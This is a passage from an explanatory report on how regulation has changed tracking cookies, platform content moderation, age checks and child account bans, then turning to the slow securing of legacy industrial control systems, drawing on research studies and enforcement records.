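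Refusing may not end tracking either, because trackers can still use cookies the visitor accepted on other sites. Rasaii and colleagues had software visit 20,000 popular sites. It accepted every cookie banner it could on the first half, then visited sites in the second half that offered a reject button and recorded which cookies the browser sent before any click. On about half of these sites, the browser sent at least one of the earlier cookies to a tracker. In the shoe shop example, the reader's consent on the news site lets the advertising company recognise her in the shop before she has answered the shop's banner.

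Clicking "reject" had no immediate effect, and 75 percent of these cookies continued even after the page reloaded. People could not avoid the problem by refusing wherever possible, because some sites make visitors either accept tracking or pay. The software accepted a banner on 5,915 sites, and 90 of them were sites of this kind, which together set more than 35 percent of the cookies that later reappeared.

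The experiment exaggerates the problem for a cautious user, since few people accept every banner on thousands of sites. The researchers also used Firefox with its protection against cross-site cookies switched off, so the results apply to browsers that allow such cookies.

Californians can opt out of tracking, but their requests may fail. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) cites researchers who completed the opt-out process on 330 websites and found that nearly 30 percent of requests failed. A European can ignore the banner, but a Californian whose request fails is still tracked by default.

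### Signals sent by the browser

People would not need to answer every site's consent request if their browser could answer for them. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) traces engineers' three attempts to build this.

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), from the early 2000s, gave websites a format for describing their data practices that software could read. A browser could then accept or refuse cookies according to its user's settings. P3P eventually died out. The format was complicated, few browsers supported it properly, and websites had little reason to take part.

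Do Not Track, which began in 2009, was much simpler. The browser sent a message asking sites not to track, and most major browsers offered the setting. But the standard did not settle what "tracking" meant, and no law required sites to comply. California's 2013 rule required sites only to disclose how they responded, so a site could lawfully ignore the signal if it said so. When Microsoft turned the setting on by default in Internet Explorer, advertisers argued that the signal no longer reflected users' choices. Browser makers have since been removing the setting.

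Global Privacy Control (GPC) works in much the same way technically. When the setting is on, the browser sends a short code with every request to tell the recipient not to sell or share the user's data. The main difference is that some US states legally require businesses to honour GPC: California since January 2021, Colorado since July 2024, Connecticut and New Jersey since 2025, and Oregon since January 2026.

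California has enforced the requirement in a few cases. The cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 over undisclosed tracking and its failure to honour GPC. Healthline, a health information site, paid $1.55 million in 2025 for sharing data about people's health-related browsing after they had opted out. The CNIL's fine on Google was about a hundred times larger than either. Regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut have also begun a joint investigation, but each case takes a lot of manual work.

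Dawoud and colleagues measured GPC's effect on 998 websites in mid-2025, of which 602 fell under the CCPA. On those 602, switching on GPC cut tracking cookies by 55 percent, and third-party ones by 41 percent. This is a substantial effect for a single setting, and far larger than Do Not Track ever had. But of the covered sites that claimed to honour GPC in their privacy policies, 39 percent showed no reduction. Some of these sites may be breaking the law, but others may not be, because the CCPA restricts selling and sharing data and does not ban the cookies themselves.

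In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) tested several ways of opting out on 7,896 websites, which they visited from California in late 2025. The advertising industry has a code for passing a person's choice from the website to the companies behind it, but 82.7 percent of the advertisers never received the code. Opting out by any method only slightly reduced the loading of advertising material, including tracking pixels (tiny images like the one in the news story).

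An advertiser that never receives the industry code can still read GPC, because the browser sends the signal with every request it makes, including those to advertisers. And a site can lawfully show an advertisement without using personal data. However, Aziz and Wilson also cite an earlier experiment in which advertisers' bids for Californians who had opted out were mostly indistinguishable from their bids for those who had not. If the advertisers had stopped using the data of people who opted out, their bids for the two groups would probably have differed.

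From 1 January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act requires browser makers to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal. The requirement applies to only a handful of companies but could greatly increase the number of people who use the signal. Suppose the signal reduces tracking cookies by 55 percent for each person who uses it. If 5 percent of visitors use it, the total falls by less than 3 percent, and if 40 percent do, it falls by 22 percent. People must still find the setting and switch it on, and websites must still obey the signal.

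### What the GDPR did to the tracking business

For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French user. They recorded which outside technology companies, or vendors, each site contacted. A week after the GDPR took effect, the number of connections between websites and vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Three-quarters of the fall came within a two-day window around the deadline, so it is hard to attribute to anything but the law.

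After the law, websites mostly kept the biggest vendors and dropped smaller ones. Market concentration rose by 17 percent, driven by Google and Facebook. Suppose 100 sites use Google and 50 use a smaller rival before the law, and 95 and 30 do afterward. The total number of connections falls from 150 to 125, but Google's share rises from 67 to 76 percent. The measured concentration rose whether or not sites asked visitors for consent, so the websites' own choices were probably responsible.

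Both effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising. Use of advertising vendors fell by 24 percent at first and was still down 6 percent at the end of the year. Concentration among those vendors rose by 25.3 percent at first and was still up 6.3 percent at the end of the year.

The law may still have been reducing vendor use after the rebound, because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade. If vendor use would otherwise have grown by 6 percent between May and December, a return to the May level would leave it about 6 percent lower than without the law. Johnson and colleagues could not measure this effect because they had no clean comparison group. Lack of enforcement is another plausible explanation for the rebound. Regulators did not impose significant fines on this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said in a survey that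 they lacked resources. Yu and colleagues measured their much larger gap between EU and other visitors after several years of fines.

Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, used data from a company that places advertisements on travel websites around the world. With a difference-in-differences design, they compared changes on sites in major European countries with changes on sites where the GDPR did not apply. The law reduced the number of cookies the company saw by 12.5 percent, so a significant number of people refused cookies when they had the chance.

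The remaining visitors were 8 percent more trackable, meaning that the company was more likely to see the same identifier again. Aridor and colleagues think that many of those who refused had already been blocking or deleting cookies. Suppose 90 people keep their cookies, while five delete theirs after each of three visits. The company sees 105 apparent visitors, 15 of whom never seem to return. If those five people refuse cookies instead, the company sees only the 90 it can recognise again. The number of cookies falls by 14 percent, although only five of the 95 people have opted out, and the company has cleaner data on the other 90.

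This may explain why advertisers gradually bid more for the visitors who remained. The company's advertising revenue fell at first, then partly recovered, and the overall decline was not statistically significant. Its predictions of who would buy did not get significantly worse either. The law therefore gave more privacy to people who refused tracking without clear harm to the company, but it may have made those who accepted easier to follow. The study covers one company in one industry, and some websites were not complying, so full compliance could have had larger effects on both privacy and the business.

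### Browser blocking and Apple's prompt

Some companies have restricted tracking without being legally required to. Between 2018 and 2020, Safari and Firefox began blocking third-party cookies by default or isolating them so that they work on only one site. Vekaria and colleagues judge that browser changes have had a faster effect on the industry than regulation has.

But the trackers adapted. An advertising company can run its code inside the shoe shop's own page, store its number as if it were the shop's cookie, and then send the number to its own server. Nearly 90 percent of websites now set *first-party* tracking cookies like this, and outside companies' code creates 96 percent of them. Vekaria and colleagues conclude that browsing with third-party cookies switched off is now largely indistinguishable from browsing before the blocking began. A 2022 study they cite found that at least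 1,150 of the 30,000 most popular sites were recreating deleted cookies from a *fingerprint*, a combination of browser and device details distinctive enough to identify someone.

Apple's tracking prompt is a stronger intervention. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone withholds the advertising number that apps had used to recognise it. In 2022 Meta's finance chief told investors that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year. That is Meta's own estimate, but it would have had no reason to expect such a loss if most people had agreed to tracking or if apps could easily get around a refusal.

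Apple's prompt differs from a cookie banner mainly in who controls it. A website designs its own banner and decides whether to obey the answer. An app developer can add a sentence of explanation to Apple's prompt, but Apple controls the buttons, can withhold the phone's advertising identifier and can remove an app that breaks its rules. Apple still has to rely on those rules to stop fingerprinting, because it can't hide every detail that might identify a phone.

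Apple also sells advertising, so it was setting terms for its competitors. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million over the way it had introduced the prompt. Supporters of regulatory restraint can fairly cite the prompt as a change that no privacy statute ordered, and critics can reply that people got this protection only because it suited a company powerful enough to impose it. European privacy law already required permission for tracking, however, so the prompt doesn't clearly show what happens without regulation.

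### The EU's plan to change the cookie rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Article 88b would have required websites to accept privacy choices that browsers send automatically. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the article from its draft in June 2026.

noyb linked its criticism of the decision to a Google lobbying paper against the article, though the paper's existence does not show that it changed any government's mind. In September, as Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, noyb and 18 other signatories called for the article's return. The Council nevertheless left it out of the position it agreed on 21 October, which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) compares with the Commission's proposal.

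| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic browser signal | Websites must obey it, and large browser makers must offer it after four years | Dropped |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | Six months | Four months |
| Where the cookie rule sits | Moves into the GDPR | Stays in the ePrivacy Directive |

The Council's version would still reduce the number of banners. A site would not need consent to count its own visitors anonymously or to measure advertisements that relate only to the page on display. Sites would have to let people refuse with one click. Tracking across websites would continue to need consent.

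A European who switches on GPC today will therefore still see most consent banners. Zimmeck and colleagues think websites could voluntarily show fewer banners to people who send the signal, and regulators could clarify its legal meaning in the EU. But GPC deals mainly with selling and sharing data, while the ePrivacy rule applies as soon as a site stores something on a device, so the signal does not cover everything that requires consent.

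None of this is law yet. According to KIberblick, the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. The Council wants to keep the rule in a directive, which would give member states 24 months to write it into national law. If the EU adopted that version at the end of 2027, websites might not have to follow it until the end of 2029, 18 years after the original deadline for cookie consent.

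## What content laws have changed on large platforms

A regulator can check a cookie banner by loading the page and looking for a button, but compliance with content laws is harder to check because someone has to judge what each post means. For years legislators avoided this problem by shielding platforms from most responsibility for their users' posts. They added duties only after a few platforms had become very large.

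### Two liability shields

Section 230 shields American services whether or not they remove harmful material. Under the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000, a service that hosts other people's posts is not liable for illegal ones it doesn't know about, but it must act promptly once it learns of them. The directive also stopped member states from ordering services to monitor everything their users post.

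Both laws are older than Facebook and YouTube. The European law did not specify how users should report a post or how many days counted as a prompt response. A company that made reporting difficult would learn of fewer illegal posts and so face less legal risk.

Filling those gaps is harder than writing a technical standard. Anyone can look up an agency's published DMARC policy. But whether a post counts as incitement under German criminal law can depend on irony, context and what the reader already knows, and two judges may disagree.

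On a large platform, even a small error rate produces many mistakes. Suppose users publish 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 are illegal, and software correctly classifies 99 percent of both illegal and lawful posts. It will catch 9,900 of the illegal posts but also flag 99,900 lawful ones, about ten for each illegal post it catches. A platform can pay people to check the flagged posts, but a short deadline makes that harder.

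Legislators may also disagree about what a change in the law should achieve. According to CSIS, Democrats in the US Congress want to narrow Section 230 in ways that would probably lead platforms to remove more content, while Republicans want to narrow it because they think platforms already suppress conservative views. Section 230's liability protection has survived largely intact, with one exception in 2018.

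### Germany sets a deadline

In August 2015, as large numbers of refugees were arriving in Germany, the justice minister, Heiko Maas, demanded that social media companies enforce existing laws against hate speech. Their voluntary efforts disappointed him. According to Eurozine's *No freedom to hate*, Twitter was deleting just 1 percent of the illegal posts users reported.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. It covered platforms with more than two million registered users in the country. Each had to give users a way to report illegal posts, remove obviously illegal ones within 24 hours and normally decide harder cases within seven days. The Act relied on offences already in the criminal code, and it did not require platforms to search for unreported illegal posts.

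Fines could reach €50 million, but only for systematic failures. This limit was meant to give platforms less reason to delete anything doubtful, since they would not be fined for one wrong decision. By September 2021 the only fine to have taken legal effect was €5 million against Facebook, for errors in a compliance report. The government fined the messaging service Telegram in 2022.

Platforms also had some control over how many complaints they received. Twitter made users pick the section of the criminal code that a post had broken and acknowledge that a false report violated its rules. The economist Olga Slivko argues in ZEW's *Legislation Effective Against Hate Speech on the Internet* that this made reporting risky for users.

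### Whether online hate fell

Twitter had banned hate speech since 2015, and it told researchers that Germany's NetzDG law had not increased its deletions. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) tested whether the law had any effect beyond Twitter's own rules by comparing Germany with Austria, where users wrote in the same language under the same rules but NetzDG did not apply.

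The study used about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion, posted between July 2016 and June 2019. The tweets came from 602 followers of the far-right party AfD who lived in Germany and 735 followers of its Austrian counterpart, the FPÖ, who lived elsewhere, mostly in Austria. Google's Perspective software scored each tweet from 0 to 100 on six measures, including "severe toxicity" and attacks on people's identity.

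The average severe toxicity score fell from 33.4 to 28.7 in Germany and from 28.4 to 28.3 in the comparison group, so the simple difference-in-difference estimate is a fall of 4.6 points. When Andres and Slivko also allowed for differences between individual users, the estimate shrank to 1.9 points, about 6 percent of the average score. Much of the larger figure probably reflected changes in who was tweeting.

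Identity attacks became 5 percent less intense, and their number fell by 11 percent, or about one fewer per user every three months. The effect disappeared in a test that assumed the law had begun a year earlier, as expected if the law was the cause.

Threats did not clearly decline. Andres and Slivko suggest two reasons. The more convincing one is that the software is worse at recognising threats. The other is that threats were already illegal, but so were the other offences that NetzDG covered.

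The researchers downloaded the tweets in May 2020, so their data exclude any that Twitter had deleted by then. Even if users wrote exactly as before, deleting the worst tweets would make the rest look milder. Readers benefit either way, but the researchers cannot cleanly separate deletion from people choosing gentler words. Perspective also measures how offensive a tweet seems, not whether it is illegal.

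*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) instead uses surviving tweets containing the word "refugee" to compare users who had been toxic before the law with users who had not. Toxicity fell by 19 percent among users whose earlier tweets had been in the most toxic quarter, and by about 5 percent among AfD followers.

The 5 percent figure is more reliable. Users chosen for unusually vicious past tweets would look milder later even without the law, because of regression to the mean. Choosing users by the party they follow largely avoids this problem and gives a result close to that of the comparison with Austria.

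A fall of that size may be hard to notice. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* draws on interviews with civil society organisations, which thought that NetzDG had done little to reduce online hate and that its reporting tools failed the people under attack. The organisations could be right about daily experience even if the statistical studies measured the average correctly.

### Whether attacks on refugees fell

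Hate crime is a better measure of harm than the tone of tweets. The Amadeu Antonio Stiftung, a German non-profit, recorded 10,080 incidents against refugees between 2016 and 2020. Jiménez Durán and colleagues asked whether such incidents fell faster after the law in places where more people followed the AfD's Facebook page, since the law should have had the most effect there.

After the law, attacks fell slightly more in places with more AfD followers per head, by an extra 1 percent for each standard deviation (a typical difference between places). The pattern held after accounting for AfD votes, refugee numbers and general internet use. Before the law, attacks had followed similar trends in places with many and few AfD followers.

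This method measures only how much more some places improved than others, so it would miss any benefit they all shared. To estimate the national effect, the researchers compared Germany with a synthetic control built from 21 other countries, using data on all types of hate crime from 2009 to 2020. They estimate that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year.

That figure is more doubtful. Germany passed the law after taking in over 1.3 million refugees in two years, and the attacks that followed their arrival might have subsided without it. Countries without a similar influx are a poor guide to how quickly that would have happened. The researchers correctly reply that attacks continued after arrivals slowed in 2016, but this does not show how many would have occurred in 2019 without the law.

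The evidence on how the law worked is more persuasive. The fall was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, which makes sense if the law made it harder to organise an attack online. Surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees, though they should have shown some if Germans had become calmer about immigration.

### Europe asks platforms to assess their own risks

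The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) had largely superseded NetzDG by 2024, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). The DSA keeps the conditional liability shield and adds duties that grow with a service's size. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services could cause serious harm, take reasonable steps to reduce the risk and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

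The platform knows its own systems best, so the law makes it identify the dangers and propose remedies. This way, lawmakers don't have to define a bad post in advance. But a company can write a long, reassuring document while changing very little, and the regulator then has to show that the document is inadequate.

The European Commission has begun to challenge platforms' risk assessments under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes two examples. The Commission called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary" because it did not properly account for outside evidence of how many children used them. The online marketplace Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce without examining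 whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products.

| Date | Company | Subject | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | X | Misleading verification badges and poor transparency | €120 million fine |
| First half of 2026 | Temu | Illegal products | €200 million fine |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Unsafe and counterfeit products | €550 million fine |
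| November 2026 | TikTok | Recommendations on its "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | Meta | Tools for reporting posts and appealing removals | Binding commitments |
| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

All three fines concern products or transparency, and none punishes a platform for leaving up a particular post. The fines so far therefore give little support to the fear that the DSA would work mainly as a censorship law. AliExpress called its fine disproportionate and said it had invested heavily in product safety, according to *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026).

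The cases that deal most directly with how platforms work are still open. In July the Commission objected to the features that keep people scrolling on Instagram and Facebook (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). In November it objected to TikTok's feed showing users more of whatever they linger on, even when the subject is sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

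These cases are slow. The Commission began investigating Meta in April 2024 and reached its preliminary view on scam advertisements in December 2026, 32 months later. Meta can still respond before any final decision.

New features have been easier to stop than established ones, as the lock-in view would predict. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case that month, and 105 days later TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. TikTok had little to lose by giving up something so new, whereas its business depends on its main feed.

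Evidence that users are safer is much thinner than evidence of enforcement. The DSA applied to the whole EU at once, so there is no comparison country like Austria, and companies may have made some of the same changes elsewhere.

The scam case is one discouraging sign. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that people in the EU saw millions of deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram billions of times. If the Commission is right, Meta identified this risk in its first four annual assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged. The Commission now proposes more specific remedies, such as checking who advertisers are and sharing warnings with banks.

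### Britain checks visitors' ages

Rules about children's access avoid some of the difficulty of judging posts, because a platform only has to know a user's age. For years most sites relied on users to state their age, so children could lie about it.

Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine companies up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Since 25 July 2025, services that allow pornography have had to use age checks that are "highly effective", such as estimating age from a photograph or matching a face to an identity document. Platforms popular with children must also keep them away from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

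Some people avoided the checks with a VPN, a service that makes a device appear to be in another country. According to Ofcom's *Online Nation* report (2025), about 650,000 people a day used VPN apps in Britain before the deadline. That number peaked at more than 1.4 million in mid-August and fell to about 900,000 by November.

VPNs also make the law's effect harder to measure. Suppose a pornography site's British visitors fall from 100 to 60 after it adds age checks, but 15 of the missing 40 are now using a VPN. The site records 40 fewer British visitors, but only 25 people have stopped visiting. Some of those 25 may have gone to a site that ignores the law. Most of the 40 will be adults, since adults must also pass the checks, so traffic is weak evidence of what children are seeing.

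Evading the rule takes effort, however. A 16-year-old who wants pornography can install a VPN, but a nine-year-old who would have come across it by accident probably won't. The checks may therefore protect younger children better than older ones, a difference that cannot be seen in overall traffic figures.

The Commission is pursuing similar protection in the EU. It has preliminarily found that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos broke the DSA, partly because they accepted users' own statements about their age.

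### Australia sets a minimum age of 16

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Companies that fail to do so can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but there are no penalties for children or parents.

In its first official figures, released in January 2026, the government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The number of children affected may be smaller, because one child may hold several accounts, and some accounts may have been dormant or have belonged to adults.

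The online safety regulator, eSafety, has since surveyed children aged 10 to 15. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 percent just before and around the deadline to 42.1 percent in March and April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. Australia has roughly two million children of that age, so the drop would mean only about 200,000 fewer of them had an account.

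Even that fall doesn't mean that many children stopped using the platforms. In the same survey, 81.5 percent of children had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. At least 39 percent were therefore using one without an account of their own, perhaps by watching YouTube without logging in or borrowing a parent's phone. This does not break the rule, which covers accounts. The rule may still do some good, since a child who is not logged in has no followers, private messages or notifications.

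The survey may understate the change. Meta began removing under-16s from 4 December, before the legal deadline. The survey's baseline was November and December, so some children had probably lost their accounts before the researchers first questioned them. The survey may also overstate the change, because children may not admit to having an account they know is forbidden.

Evasion explains only part of the result. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a commercial survey in which 78 percent of under-16s still had access. Only 31 percent had ever undergone a face scan to verify their age, and close to half of those, or about 15 percent of all the children, said they had passed as 16 or older. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) also attributes continued use to weak age verification. Platforms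 could do much more to verify ages before evasion became the main obstacle.

Evidence that children moved to other platforms is mixed. The commercial survey found children moving to YouTube Kids and Discord, which the rule does not cover. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports that nearly 22 percent were on Pinterest, but this is weak evidence of a move without a figure from before the ban. Holt also reports that eSafety found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots.

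The Australian government has replied that minimum drinking ages work in a similar way (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). Many teenagers drink despite the law, and few people would abolish it for that reason. The comparison is fair, but it only shows that an imperfect rule can be worth having. Australia would still need to show that its social media ban reduces harm.

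Social media also presents families with a collective action problem. A child who stays off it alone misses out on what friends are doing, but misses less as more of them leave. About four in five children still use the platforms, so a family that keeps its child off them, as the rule intends, gets little of that benefit.

The published figures do not measure children's welfare, the outcome that matters most. eSafety plans to track the rule's effects for two years. The best evidence so far concerns older people. Andres and Slivko cite a study of Facebook's gradual rollout at American universities, which found that the site harmed students' mental health, and an experiment in which people who deactivated their accounts reported greater well-being. Neither result shows that younger teenagers benefit from a legal minimum age, particularly if they keep watching without an account. The High Court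 had scheduled hearings on challenges to the law for November 2026.

### An American law that widened liability

The exception to Section 230 is FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, which President Trump signed in April 2018. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. It also allowed states to prosecute websites, and victims to sue them, over some conduct that Section 230 had protected.

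Sites reacted at once. Craigslist, the classified advertising service, closed its US personal ads section before the law was signed. Most of those ads had nothing to do with trafficking, but removing the whole section was cheaper than checking each ad and risking prosecution for a mistake.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that by March 2021 prosecutors had used the new offence only once and no victim had won damages under the law's new provision. Prosecutors already had other tools, such as laws against racketeering and money laundering, and had brought at least 11 cases against the operators of sex-advertising sites between 2014 and 2020.

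The closures suggest that the law changed behaviour without producing many prosecutions. But the office also found that investigations had become harder. Backpage, the largest site, had answered police requests for information. After it closed, the market scattered across many sites, some of them overseas, with operators less willing to help. A 2019 FBI document described a significant fall in the bureau's ability to identify trafficking victims and find the people exploiting them.

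Sex workers reported other harm. Blunt and Wolf surveyed 98 of them online for *Erased* (2020). Almost three-quarters said their income had become less stable, and about a third said violence from clients had increased. Online advertising had let them work indoors and check clients in advance. The survey was small, its respondents were not a random sample, and the group that ran it opposed the law, so the proportions may not apply to sex workers in general.

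FOSTA may not have caused all of this harm. The FBI seized Backpage under existing law on 6 April 2018, five days before the president signed FOSTA, and nobody can neatly separate the effects of the two events. The prosecution of Backpage shows that the most important site could be shut down without FOSTA, which weakens the case for the law however much of the later harm it caused.

FOSTA also failed most of Kraakman's conditions for using a gatekeeper. A classified advertising site had no reliable way to tell trafficking from consensual sex work, and the advertisers could move abroad. NetzDG required platforms to respond to specific complaints and punished only systematic failure, whereas FOSTA threatened their operators with prison over a whole category of activity, and some platforms stopped hosting that category.

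### Lawful posts that disappear

Critics of NetzDG expected platforms to react similarly, by deleting anything that might be illegal. An early example came in January 2018, when Twitter temporarily blocked the satirical magazine *Titanic* after it parodied an AfD politician's remarks about Muslims.

In the early totals, Facebook removed 21.2 percent of the posts reported under the law and Twitter 10.8 percent, according to a study published by the Counter Extremism Project. The study concluded that companies had not adopted a policy of "take down, ask later". Andres and Slivko also cite an experiment in which Twitter deleted 3.5 percent of reported hateful tweets and 2.1 percent of unreported ones. These figures are better evidence of too little removal than of too much.

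However, platforms preferred to delete posts under their own rules, which kept those deletions out of the NetzDG statistics. A low official removal rate is therefore weak evidence that platforms left lawful posts up. The Future of Free Speech, an American research centre that campaigns for free expression, tracked comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden in 2023. Its 2024 report found that between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of the deleted comments, depending on the sample, were lawful.

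This shows that most deleted comments are legal, but not that NetzDG caused the deletions. Platforms ban spam, insults and much other lawful content, and page owners and commenters can delete comments themselves. Showing that the law caused the deletions would require a comparison with a country that had no such law.

People may also avoid a subject for fear of deletion. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that toxic users paid less attention to refugees and terrorism after the law, relative to other users. They found no sign that users were complaining more about censorship or withdrawing from controversial debate, and concluded that most did not feel stifled. A critic could object that the data miss people who decided not to tweet about immigration. The studies also disagree about how far the effect spread, as Andres and Slivko found no change in tweets on other topics, while Jiménez Durán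 and colleagues found that toxicity fell across all subjects.

Supporters of the law reply that hate speech also drives people out of public discussion. Maas argued that threats and defamation were silencing their targets. Some evidence supports this view. Using comparisons with other platforms and other countries, Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that NetzDG raised the number of users on the platforms it covered by 8.1 percent. If users had felt censored, the number should have fallen. But many of the added users may only read, so the figure cannot show that the targets of abuse were speaking more.

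Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, recommend that moderation laws be narrow and enforce only existing restrictions on speech. They also suggest that AI could soften hateful posts instead of removing them. This would keep more of the conversation online, but having a company rewrite someone's opinion is arguably more intrusive than deleting it.

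The DSA requires platforms to explain why they removed a post and to provide a way to appeal. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had made appeals too difficult on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has promised to make it easier to report illegal posts and to challenge removals. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives the company four months from 30 November 2026 to make these changes.

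## Securing industrial control systems built to last decades

Updating the software that opens a valve at a waterworks may require shutting off the water, whereas a social media company can change its reporting form for every user with one update. The valve's controller may also be decades old. Power grids, pipelines and water systems are therefore a hard test of whether anyone can change infrastructure already in use without excessive expense or disruption.

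### What the systems do

The US government calls this equipment *operational technology* (OT), which GAO, the audit office of Congress, defines as systems that interact with the physical environment. In a water plant, a sensor measures the water level in a tank. A programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer, reads the sensor and starts a pump when the level falls too low. An operator watches the level on a screen and can change the level at which the pump starts. Supervisory software, known as SCADA, gathers readings from many sites so one control room can run pumps dozens of miles apart.

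Power companies use similar equipment to open and close circuit breakers, and pipeline companies use it to control pumps and valves. A wrong command to a controller can overflow a tank, cut off a town's electricity or damage a machine that takes months to replace, whereas a fault in an office computer may only lose a document.

### Why old equipment accepts any command

Modbus, one of the most common languages for this equipment, dates from 1979. A Modbus message names a device and tells it to report a value or change one, but has no field for proving who sent it. The device acts on any message in the right format. That was reasonable when the wires ran inside a single plant, because anyone who could send a message had already passed the plant's physical security. Companies later connected these networks to their offices and to the internet so that staff and suppliers could work remotely.

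Modbus has no authentication, and Censys, an internet monitoring firm, found that most of the low-level protocols it studied had none either (Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report*).

Engineers have had secure versions of industrial protocols since the early 2000s. In February 2026 CISA, the US cyber security agency, published findings from interviews with operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture about why so few companies use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that the main barrier was cost. Upgrading a component to support secure messages can cost as much as the component did, and some suppliers also charge a licence fee. A utility that paid $5,000 each for 400 controllers could face another $2 million in upgrade costs, not counting training.

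Operators mostly want *signing*, which lets a device verify who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Part of the resistance comes from many operators' mistaken assumption that they would also have to encrypt every message, which makes faults harder to diagnose. Better guidance might persuade some of them at little expense.

Other worries are harder to dismiss. Some messages that protect power equipment must arrive within 3 milliseconds. If a message normally takes 1.5 milliseconds, and old processors add 1 millisecond to sign it and another to check it, it takes 3.5 milliseconds and arrives too late. Signing also relies on digital certificates, which expire. A web browser shows a warning when a certificate has expired, but a controller might discard a safety message. Some operators therefore considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them once they trusted the system.

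### Why owners put off replacing and patching

Suppose a utility keeps its controllers for 25 years and replaces 4 percent of them annually. Even if every new controller were secure starting today, 60 percent of the old ones would still be running in ten years. The utility would not retire the last of them for 25 years, and until then it would have to work around their insecure protocols.

Patching a controller's software would be cheaper than replacing the controller, but it may require a shutdown. For *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who had written, applied or audited the security rules for the US power grid. Thirteen said that work on equipment that must run around the clock needs meticulous planning. One added that even an idle generating unit is dangerous to work on. If a plant shuts down for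 maintenance once a year, a patch released a month after the shutdown may have to wait eleven months.

Some plants also have separate safety systems that stop a process before it explodes or releases something toxic. An assessor certifies each system in a particular configuration, so changing its software can require new tests. The owner has to weigh the definite cost of patching now, and a small chance that the patch causes a failure, against an attack that may never come. Putting off the patch often makes sense for the owner, even though a nearby town would bear much of the loss if an attack succeeded.

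### A blackout leads to binding rules

American power companies set up the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) as a voluntary body after a blackout in 1965. Members of Congress were drafting bills for mandatory rules by 1998, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), but none had passed when the largest blackout in the grid's history struck the north-east on 14 August 2003. Policymakers and industry representatives then argued for mandatory rules, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Explainer*, and Congress provided for them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

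The blackout happened because power lines touched overgrown trees and an alarm system failed to alert the operators, not because of hackers. But the law Congress passed afterward also covered cyber security and expressly applied to existing facilities as well as new ones. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) therefore never had to stretch the meaning of an older law to regulate equipment already in service.

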